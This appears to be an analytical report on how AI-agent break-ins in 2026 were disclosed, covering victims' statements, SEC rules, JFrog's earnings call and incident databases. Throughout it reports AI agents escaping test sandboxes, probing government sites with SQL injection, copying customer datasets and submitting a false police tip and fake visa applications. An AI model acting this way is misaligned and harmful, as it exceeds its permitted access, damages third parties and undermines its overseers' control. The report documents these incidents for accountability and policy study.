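Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) cover a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) had called the impact of this and similar cases minimal. The two statements are compatible, because the police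 objected to the delay and Anthropic was describing the damage. The false tip is also a borderline case under the definition used here, since the model did not break into anything.

Anthropic's post did not name the websites. According to Willison's collection of quotations, two people with knowledge of the incidents told The New York Times that another of the sites belonged to the US State Department, where Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. So public bodies don't always disclose these incidents themselves.

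Victims may not know that anything has happened. On June 17, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website and tried a basic SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web request. Outside researchers found the traces and told the department on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The department replied that a review had found no evidence of an impact on its services. This answer is narrow, because a break-in can expose data without disrupting services. But the researchers, Cable, Chiu and colleagues, judged that the hacking attempt had failed and found no sign that agents had obtained non-public information, as they report in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). The researchers did not confidently attribute the attempt to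 OpenAI.

The University of New Mexico is a similar case. Cable and colleagues found that agents tried to hack it in late May, and the attempt was still undisclosed when they published their findings in September, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). The university may not have noticed the attempt.

Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). This is the clearest example of a non-commercial victim being open about a successful attack.

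### Anthropic as the affected company

In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's own business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

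Cathedral, a security start-up, attracts attention by breaking into a famous AI company, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Their factual claims conflict less than their dispute suggests. Agents could have reached salary records without touching model weights, so both companies may be describing the intrusion accurately but emphasising different parts of it.

Outsiders can compare the bug-bounty rules with what Cathedral says it did, and customers can check whether Anthropic notified them. It is harder to establish how much data the agents could have reached and how much they copied. That would require Anthropic's access logs and Cathedral's record of its agents' commands, preferably reviewed by someone neither company pays.

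Anthropic could answer Cathedral in public, but the companies that Claude broke into could hardly dispute Anthropic's description of the damage publicly without identifying themselves, and none has done so.

### Whether the cases fit the prediction

The theory of disclosure predicted that unnamed vendors would stay silent and named ones would reframe what happened. The table also shows whether the agents got in, because that may matter as much as who the victim was.

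| Affected party | Commercial? | Did agents get in? | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About nine victims in Irregular's tests | Mostly companies | Yes | None known |
| Anthropic, in the Cathedral case | Yes | Yes | Confirmed a limited intrusion and disputed its severity |
| Australian government | No | Yes | Disclosed the access |
| Epoch AI | No | Probed the site, but reached no private data | Published its own report |
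| Wikimedia Foundation | No | Edited wikis, but failed to exploit a tool | Listed what it had found |
| Philadelphia police | No | No, but sent a false tip | Criticised the delay |
| US Education Department | No | No | Reported no evidence of an impact on services |

The victims in Irregular's tests and "Organization 1" in the July case stayed silent, which fits the prediction. But it is fairer to group victims by whether the developer named them than by whether they are anonymous today, because a victim that speaks stops being anonymous. Grouped this way, being unnamed doesn't guarantee silence, even for a company. The Philadelphia police spoke although Anthropic's post had not named them, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI did.

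The nine victims' silence is also weaker evidence than it seems. They all come from one contractor's tests, so a single cause, such as a request for discretion during repairs, could explain why most of them stayed silent. Some may be small businesses that no reporter would call. Others may have told their customers privately and seen no reason to tell anyone else.

There is even less evidence that named companies reframe incidents. Outside the July case, Anthropic's answer to Cathedral is the only example here from a business, and that answer may be accurate.

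Non-commercial victims seem to have spoken more plainly, but most of them had easier things to say. Epoch AI could report that the agents had reached no private data, and the police could criticize someone else's delay. Only the Australian government clearly had to admit that an agent had obtained information it should not have. A better test would compare businesses and public bodies after equally serious break-ins, but one government is too small a sample.

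## What securities law makes a listed vendor disclose

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the public that an AI agent has broken into their systems. A company whose shares trade in the United States has less choice, because it must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within days of judging it material. Of the four companies that published accounts of the July break-in, only JFrog is listed. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are private and file no regular reports for investors.

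### From break-in to filing

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) added the disclosure rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, because it believed that companies were under-reporting attacks and that their reports varied too much in timing and detail.

A company that discovers an incident must first decide whether it is material. The SEC uses the courts' test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold. A company must also consider its reputation, customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits, and it should resolve doubts in investors' favour.

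The company must then file within four business days of judging the incident material, regardless of when it discovered the incident. To keep companies from gaining time by putting off that judgment, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members, and a company extending the deadlines in its response plan to hold off a filing. A company also may not delay the judgment because its investigation is unfinished if it already knows that an intruder copied large amounts of its most important data. This standard is looser than the SEC's first proposal, "as soon as reasonably practicable", which commenters feared would make companies judge incidents they did not yet understand.

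Hugging Face would not have had to disclose the break-in any sooner under this rule. It cut the agents off on Monday, July 13, and announced the break-in on Thursday. If it had been a listed company and had judged the break-in material that Thursday, its filing would have been due by Wednesday, July 22, a day after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. The SEC had proposed a longer list that included the date of discovery, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. It dropped these items after commenters warned that the details could help attackers. A company can also leave out technical information that would hamper its response. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the facts that outsiders most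 need to check a vendor's account. The loss of the discovery date matters especially because there is evidence that some companies report a late one.

If a company does not yet know something that the rule requires it to disclose, it has to amend the filing later. The Attorney General can postpone a filing by up to 30 days, and then by another 30, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify up to 60 more days, and the SEC can extend the delay further. A vendor might get a delay if AI agents are exploiting an unpatched flaw in widely used software, but not just because it wants to finish its own investigation.

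The rule is less strict for foreign companies that qualify for separate treatment. They only have to give US investors what they disclose or publicise elsewhere, so if a foreign vendor has disclosed nothing elsewhere, the rule doesn't require it to disclose anything in the US. JFrog is an Israeli company, but it files the same quarterly reports as American ones, and the full rule applies to it.

### A flaw in software that customers run

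Item 1.05 applies only to a "cybersecurity incident". *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines this as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" that puts those systems, or the information in them, at risk. A registrant is a company that files with the SEC. Its information systems are electronic resources that it owns or uses, organised to handle its own information in support of its operations.

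An AI agent's break-in can meet this definition, which does not depend on who the intruder was or whether anyone intended harm. The requirement that the company own or use the system is harder to meet.

OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, which ran on OpenAI's own machines, probably falls outside the definition because it handled OpenAI's information and supported OpenAI's operations. JFrog arguably still "owned" the software, since customers only license it, but ownership alone isn't enough. On a plain reading of the definition, agents could exploit the same flaw at hundreds of JFrog's customers without causing a reportable incident at JFrog.

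If agents exploited the flaw in JFrog's cloud service, JFrog would have to decide whether the incident was material, because it runs the machines. Its listed customers might have to do the same, because the SEC makes no exception for data that a company keeps on a supplier's systems. An incident at a supplier may require a filing from the supplier, the customer, both or neither. But customers generally don't have to ask questions outside their usual channels, so a listed company whose dataset OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face could rely largely on what Hugging Face told it.

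Item 1.05 therefore seems to have required no disclosure from any of the four companies in July, because three were private and there is no sign that agents entered the fourth's own systems.

The definition also seems to exclude most of what a listed AI developer's models do to other people. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are both listed, but the break-ins by their models endangered other companies' systems, and the rule covers danger to the filer's own systems.

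Drawing the line here is defensible because software makers fix flaws constantly, and investors would learn little from a filing about each one. Customers can already learn about flaws from security advisories. But under this rule, the company best placed to describe a flaw has no duty to report it, even in the few cases where the flaw matters a great deal.

### Risk factors and half-truths

Older rules do reach product flaws. In 2011 guidance, SEC staff acknowledged that no disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cyber incidents, but listed several that could require a company to discuss them. These include the requirements to describe its business, its legal proceedings and its risk factors, the section of an annual report on what could go wrong. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a law firm alert, confirms that this guidance and a 2018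 update remained in place when the SEC adopted Item 1.05.

A listed company must disclose its risk factors no matter who owns the affected machine. If flaws in Artifactory might drive away enough customers to matter to investors, JFrog has to disclose that risk. Listed companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity threats, but that requirement too covers only threats to their own systems.

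Anti-fraud law applies to whatever a company tells investors, including on a conference call. It forbids false statements about material facts and half-truths that mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make any other statement misleading. A vendor with no duty to report an incident may therefore be legally safer saying nothing than giving a partial account, which gives its lawyers one more reason to recommend silence.

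#### The rules in late 2026

Item 1.05 still appears to be in force in late 2026, but the SEC is reconsidering much of what it makes companies disclose. In *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, Hunton expects a proposal to streamline recurring disclosures and names risk factors and cybersecurity among the possible topics. One idea, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, is to simplify the annual description of cybersecurity policies and governance, which would not affect incident reports. Cuts to risk factors would matter more for a company like JFrog, because risk factors are the main place where investors would read about flaws in its products.

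The SEC has also proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains. The proposal was still pending on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The four-day deadline would stay, because the proposal replaces only quarterly reports. But a calendar-year company that learns of a new product risk in September would normally update its risk factors in November. Under semiannual reporting, it could wait for its annual report early the next year.

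### JFrog's August 6 call

JFrog announced its second-quarter results on August 6, ten days after publishing its blog post about the flaws. According to the transcript of the call with analysts, *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), JFrog's executives did not mention the incident in their prepared remarks.

JFrog's chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, described a wave of AI-powered attacks on open-source software and said that customers using one of the company's security products had stayed protected. Chief financial officer Ed Grabscheid said JFrog was encouraging self-hosting customers to move to its cloud as they looked for something better suited to "the rapidly changing security environment". Neither told investors that AI agents had recently exploited flaws in the self-hosted product.

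The omission was probably lawful. JFrog's blog post and OpenAI's update naming Artifactory were already public, and the first analyst to speak asked about the incident, so at least some investors knew. Leaving out something investors already know seldom changes the "total mix" of information. Prepared remarks also focus on the past quarter, and OpenAI did not tell JFrog about the first flaw until July 6.

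The analysts' questions were more revealing, because they asked for things that JFrog had not published.

| What analysts asked | What Ben Haim answered | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Had the incident delayed any sales? | JFrog had a "great partnership" with OpenAI and had repaired the flaw fast | Whether any sales had slipped |
| How had self-hosting customers reacted? | JFrog had been transparent with them | Their reaction |
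| What had JFrog done to make sure they installed the patch? | It had released one immediately, but installing it was outside JFrog's control | How many had installed it |
| Could the incident turn into a positive for demand? | It "can become a tailwind" if customers see the cloud as safer | Whether customers were in fact moving |

The analysts had practically suggested calling the incident a "tailwind", although the word sounds brazen for a flaw in JFrog's own product. Needham's analyst thought JFrog had handled the incident very well. Raymond James's analyst called it a strong argument for adopting the cloud, then asked whether JFrog could turn it into a positive. Ben Haim said only that it could become a tailwind. He may be right, since customers who find it a burden to patch their own copies have a good reason to let JFrog do it.

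Ben Haim's statements about the past are easier to check, and some were too favourable. He said on the call that OpenAI contacted JFrog "immediately" after its model found a vulnerability, but at least ten days passed before anyone told JFrog. JFrog's blog post had also said "immediately", but Ben Haim, unlike the post, was counting from the model's discovery. He also said that JFrog had been dealing with the matter for two weeks, although OpenAI had first reported it a month earlier. He may have meant the period since OpenAI's public announcement on July 21.

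A shareholder would find it hard to build a fraud case on these remarks. They would have to show that the errors mattered to investors, who probably cared more about lost sales than about how promptly OpenAI had sent its report. US law also gives extra protection to predictions, such as the "tailwind" remark, when a company labels them as predictions and warns that they may prove wrong, as JFrog did at the start of the call.

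#### Whether the flaws were material to JFrog

Self-managed software brought in $76.3 million of JFrog's $163.8 million in revenue that quarter, or 47 percent. Accountants often use 5 percent as a rough first test of materiality. To lose 5 percent of its total revenue, JFrog would have had to lose about 11 percent of its self-managed revenue, not counting customers who moved to its cloud. That makes a material loss possible but not especially likely. The calculation leaves out reputational harm and lawsuits, which the SEC also expects companies to consider.

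JFrog raised its revenue forecast for the year on the same call, so its managers apparently did not expect many customers to leave. The other good figures are weaker evidence about the incident. For example, JFrog reported keeping 97 percent of its recurring business, but that figure covers the period to June 30, before customers had heard about the flaws.

The share price after the call also can't show how investors reacted to Ben Haim's answers, because the company reported strong results and raised its forecast the same afternoon.

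JFrog also had commercial reasons to speak warmly of OpenAI. Grabscheid said the company now had four "foundational AI labs" as customers. It had won one of them that quarter from a competitor whose product could not handle the lab's traffic. When an analyst asked how much the new lab had contributed to revenue, Grabscheid gave no figure. Ben Haim said such customers make JFrog "100x stronger" because they push its products to the limit, and he gave the OpenAI incident as his example. He may well mean it, as OpenAI's staff did find flaws that JFrog needed to fix. But investors cannot tell from the call how much business JFrog would risk by criticising an AI lab.

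JFrog told listeners that its report for the quarter to June 30 would contain more information. The risk factors in that report are worth comparing with those in the previous quarter's report. A warning in the earlier report that attackers "could" exploit flaws in JFrog's products would have been fair with respect to this incident, because JFrog had not yet heard of it. If JFrog repeated such a warning in August without adding that AI agents had already exploited the flaws, it would be using the kind of language for which the SEC punished companies in 2024.

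### Four victims that the SEC penalised for minimising

The 2024 cases arose from the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds makes network-management software that customers run themselves. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in its updates and used it to enter customers' networks. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point learned that year that the same hackers had probably been in their systems, and Mimecast learned it in 2021. All four were technology companies listed on US exchanges.

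On October 22, 2024 the SEC announced settlements with all four. It found that each had negligently minimised the intrusion in its public statements.

| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described cybersecurity risks as hypothetical | It knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of its email messages | It knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
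| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | It knew of the intrusion | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Disclosed the attack, including the theft of some source code | It left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

The SEC also faulted Unisys's disclosure controls, the procedures that are supposed to get bad news to the people who write the filings. All four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their statements predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on the older rules against misleading investors. Those rules would also cover a vendor like JFrog, whose incident falls outside the definition in Item 1.05.

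Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of "playing Monday morning quarterback", or criticising decisions in hindsight, and of penalising companies for omitting details that would not have mattered to investors. They also warned that companies would protect themselves by filling their reports with trivia. The SEC's own explanation of Item 1.05 gives them some support, since the SEC said there that the rule focuses on an incident's impact rather than its details.

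The dissent is most persuasive about Mimecast, which had told investors about the attack and was faulted over the level of detail it gave. It is weakest on Unisys. A reader told that hackers "could" steal data will naturally assume they haven't, and it doesn't take hindsight to see that Unisys knew otherwise. Avaya's statement lies in between. It was accurate about email but left out the 145 files in cloud storage, and whether it misled investors depends on what those files contained.

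#### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. It sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about SolarWinds' risk factors and about the 8-K it filed just after the attack became public. The judge let the SEC pursue a claim that the company had lied about its security practices in a statement on its website. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, but by then the two commissioners who had dissented in 2024 were part of its majority.

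SolarWinds is the closest match to JFrog, because both companies made software through which intruders reached other organisations. The main difference is that the SolarWinds hackers entered the company's own systems to plant their code, whereas OpenAI's agents found flaws that were already in Artifactory and, as far as anyone has reported, never entered JFrog's systems. Only an attack like the one on SolarWinds would count as a cybersecurity incident under today's definition and trigger Item 1.05, though an investor might be equally worried by either event.

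After the dismissal, a vendor has less reason to fear SEC action over a vague or flattering account of an incident. But the 2024 settlements fit a longer pattern of enforcement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier SEC cases over risks that companies left undisclosed or described as hypothetical, including a $35 million settlement with Altaba, formerly Yahoo, in 2018 and a $100 million one with Facebook in 2019. An appointee of President Trump led the SEC at the time of both. Shareholders can also sue, whatever the SEC decides.

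### How often company filings cover AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* also measures how well securities filings cover AI incidents in general. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They sorted both incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, mostly using AI models. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

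For 1,901 incidents, at least one of these companies had filed an annual report before the incident and another regular report after it. The researchers checked whether each report named the type of risk involved in the incident. In 950 cases, half of the total, no company named it in either report. In 845 cases, a company named it in both. In 99 cases, a company named it only in the later report, and in 7 cases, only in the earlier one.

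Filings missed 98 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, but only 33 percent of system failures, a group that includes security vulnerabilities. The share of all matched incidents that filings missed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

But a general sentence about AI can be enough to count as naming a type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. When a company had already warned about a type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or made changes that added nothing about that risk. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized.

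Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Li, No and Wang's finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely associated with later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance, because companies had started to include the warnings whether or not they faced much danger. Warnings about AI have spread even faster, from 12 percent of S&P 500 companies in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. A company that lists many risks will often have listed the right one by chance. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 54 percent of system failures still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62 percent in the real data.

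The headline figure of 50 percent also depends on how finely the risks are sorted. The share of incidents that filings missed falls to 42 percent with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26 percent if any warning about AI counts. Five very large companies account for about three quarters of the matched incidents. A harm that is serious for its victims may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders, so a missed incident is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

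Of the 9,001 AI incidents in the study, 6,771 involved no AI provider or deployer registered with the SEC, so they could not have appeared in a filing. OpenAI, which is not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The study is also limited to filings by companies that provided or deployed the AI system, so it leaves out the companies that the system harmed. For the July break-in, that means looking for warnings from OpenAI, which files none, and not checking what JFrog told its investors about Artifactory.

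## How distorted accounts enter AI incident databases

People who want to know how often AI systems break into other companies' computers usually turn to AI incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues, for example, took their 9,001 incidents from three of them. Database maintainers seldom investigate incidents themselves and work from published accounts, so a company can keep an incident out of the count by staying silent, or affect how the entry describes it by publishing a slanted account.

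### How the databases find and sort incidents

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), which took the CVE programme as one of its models (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Volunteers supply the material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read about incidents, so an incident that no journalist has covered is unlikely to get an entry.

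Each incident normally has one entry, to which editors add later articles, lawsuits and company responses. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to accept an event if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors then fill in four main fields: the developer, the deployer (whoever was operating the system), the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these fields covers the cause, so editors have to fit it into a description of about 500 characters.

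Atherton and McGregor rank company disclosures alongside court filings and regulators' notices as the best sources for a new entry, but warn that such documents can be "self-protective about responsibility". They add that the strongest entries often combine these documents with journalism.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or otherwise as unrelated. If the articles about an event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in highly ranked outlets. All the models that the OECD names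 are OpenAI's, so the company's models classify incidents that its own models cause. There is no evidence that this has affected the entries.

The monitor handles long-running stories poorly. It writes the summary when it creates an entry, and it collects articles for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases of self-harm linked to chatbots and found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

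### How 1,000 incidents become 36

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

An incident must pass every filter, so the overall rate is the product of the individual rates. The rates below are invented, and the example assumes that record-keeping and the definition remove no incidents.

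| Filter | Share that passes | Incidents left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the incident | 0.6 | 600 |
| Somebody recognises that an AI system caused it | 0.4 | 240 |
| Somebody discloses it | 0.3 | 72 |
| The database picks it up | 0.5 | 36 |

If the disclosure rate doubled to 0.6, the database would contain 72 incidents. AI-caused incidents would appear to double on a chart of the entries, even though companies were only disclosing a larger share of them.

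More searching probably contributed to the rise in reported incidents in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found several break-ins, one from January. Models had also become better at hacking, so some of the rise may be real, but the number of entries can't show how much.

The share of incidents attributed to each cause is even easier to distort, because vendors have more reason to disclose some causes than others. Suppose that agents broke into 500 of the 1,000 victims through weak passwords and the other 500 through zero-days. Victims disclose 10 percent of the password cases and 50 percent of the zero-day cases, so the overall rate is still 30 percent. The database again contains 36 incidents, but 30 of them involve zero-days and only 6 involve passwords. A reader would conclude that five out of six break-ins took unusual skill,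 although the true share is half.

The effect on recorded severity is harder to predict. Amir, Levi and Livne's results suggest that companies hide their worse attacks, which would make the recorded incidents look too mild, but journalists' preference for dramatic stories would have the opposite effect.

#### What the counts can still show

A well-documented entry proves that a type of incident can happen, no matter how many other cases are missing from the database. For example, one case of agents escaping a sandbox and breaking into another company shows that agents can do this.

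Mengesha and colleagues think so many incidents go unreported that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The invented example supports them, because twelve entries for each of the 36 incidents would total 432, still well below 1,000. This reasoning fails when one famous case accounts for most of the entries in a narrow category.

An incident database can still show trends accurately if the share of incidents it records stays the same. If real incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and the database records 3.6 percent of them in both periods, its count rises from 36 to 54, also a 50 percent increase. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods. They also divide harm by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, to distinguish more dangerous systems from more widely used ones. They could not classify the trend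 in cyberattacks with this method, partly because attackers don't report their failures.

AI developers could report incident rates for their own tests, since they know how many they run. Anthropic's July post reported break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. The rates aren't comparable, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but either one is more informative than a count alone.

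### The July intrusion in both databases

The AI Incident Database covers the break-in at Hugging Face in a single entry, *Incident 1604* (2026). The OECD's earliest entry on it, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility.

| Field | AIID | OECD, July 21 | What the companies' accounts support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI for both | OpenAI | OpenAI for both |
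| Harmed parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face | "Business" | Also a Modal customer, and users whose credentials the agents misused |
| Cause | A vulnerability in a package-registry proxy | A malfunction during testing | Several Artifactory flaws, a credential that OpenAI shared with its agents, and missed warnings |
| Escape from the sandbox | Early July | No date | Agents first reached the internet on May 26 |
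| Data reached | Test solutions | No customer data stolen | Five customer datasets, an internal database and source code |

The AIID's entry is right about OpenAI and careful about attribution. Its description opens with "OpenAI reported" and uses "allegedly" for the break-in itself.

The field for harmed parties is weaker. An earlier copy of the entry, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), had eight reports attached and the later version has twelve, but both list the same two harmed parties. Both versions include a Reuters article with a headline about a compromised customer at a second company, but neither lists that customer as harmed. The customer is easy to overlook because nobody has publicly named it, but Atherton and McGregor allow editors to enter a class of victims instead of a name. Omitting Modal is fair because the evidence indicates that the agents did not compromise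 its platform. Whether JFrog should be listed is less clear, since the agents exploited its product on OpenAI's machines.

The editor's notes place the escape in early July, which makes it look as if OpenAI had days to notice its agents when it had weeks, as a Washington Post article attached to the same entry reports. An editor probably compressed the story, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for the later date.

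Of the twelve reports, eight are news articles and three are company posts. The last is a technical reconstruction that researchers from Parse published in September. The notes now also mention nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack. OpenAI said Parse's findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

The AIID marks an entry as "Responded" when a company has answered, but readers can learn little from that label about whether the company took responsibility. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and found that accountability did not necessarily increase when a responsible party could be identified. Whether anyone responded, and what the response consisted of, depended heavily on who built the technology and who was harmed.

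#### Twelve entries for one story

The OECD monitor has at least twelve entries, dated July 21 to September 6, that describe the intrusion or stem from news about it. Some cover later developments. OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) is about a bill in Congress, and OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about a pause in OpenAI's testing. Others describe the break-in again with different facts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) correctly dates it to July 11–13. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), entered a day later, dates it to July 22, after OpenAI had announced it.

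The entries also differ on who was breached. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that the models breached Hugging Face and four other platforms. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), from the same day, reports that they broke into one customer's account at Modal but not its core platform. Three days later, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) listed Modal itself as breached, even though an earlier entry had already included Modal's correction.

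The error that most favours a vendor is in the July 21 entry, whose summary includes the words "no customer data was stolen". Hugging Face had written on July 16 that it was still checking whether the intruder had affected customer data, so the entry gives a definite answer to a question the company had left open. Dubach's summary of the company's later findings includes the five customer datasets, but the monitor's published method has no step for rewriting a summary when the facts change.

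Two later entries treat harm that had already happened as a future risk. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the break-in to an experimental mode of OpenAI's coding tool, although OpenAI's technical report attributes it to agents running hacking tests. The entry, which was written by software, also states that no harm had occurred and labels the event a hazard. OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's models identifying nine zero-days in Artifactory. It also uses the hazard label, stating that "no actual harm or incident has occurred yet". The entry is dated August 31, after OpenAI had published its timeline of the harm.

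Most of these errors seem to come from condensing a few articles into three sentences. They don't consistently favour vendors, since one helped Hugging Face and another hurt Modal. The Artifactory entry, however, resembles JFrog's own presentation of the flaws. JFrog wrote that OpenAI's models had "identified previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities" during a security evaluation, and that these "could be exploited". JFrog's post did mention the attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the monitor used the post, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

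Still, wording like JFrog's can affect how a database classifies an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to presume that proof-of-concept demonstrations are out of scope if nobody has been harmed. If JFrog's sentence had been the only public account, an editor following their guide would probably have filed the flaws as an "issue", the AIID's term for a danger not yet known to have caused harm.

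### The flaws in the CVE catalogue

The CVE catalogue also distinguishes poorly between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. JFrog is authorised to issue CVE numbers, so it numbers and describes the flaws in its own products.

On July 27 JFrog published 13 Artifactory flaws. Willison and the news site BleepingComputer, whose list ToolsLib (2026) relays, both counted eight credited to OpenAI staff. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) shows another OpenAI credit, on a flaw from August 12. JFrog's table describes most of the July flaws with "may" or "could". It gives each flaw's severity, affected versions and dates, but has no column for whether anyone has exploited it.

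MITRE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) is typical of the July records. It lists an OpenAI employee as the finder of a flaw that could give an attacker extra privileges. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" in a field for exploitation on July 27. A week later the security company Tenable updated *JFrog Artifactory < 7.111.18* (2026), the entry its scanner uses to find unpatched copies of Artifactory. The entry lists exploit availability as "False".

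These fields may be correct. OpenAI's credits could include flaws that its staff or models found but that no agent used in an attack, and Tenable's field may refer only to exploit code that anyone can download.

CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which federal agencies must fix by a deadline. In early September it included none of the July 27 flaws, and therefore none of the eight. stack.watch's *Artifactory JFrog Artifactory* shows only two Artifactory flaws on the list, both of which JFrog published in August.

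One of those two seems to come from the July case. CISA added CVE-2026-66384 on August 27, the same week OpenAI published its technical report. Paganini (2026) connects the listing to OpenAI's agents in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*. CISA also listed a Linux flaw at the same time that agents had used inside OpenAI's network on July 19. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* calls CVE-2026-66384 "the Artifactory zero-day", although OpenAI described more than one.

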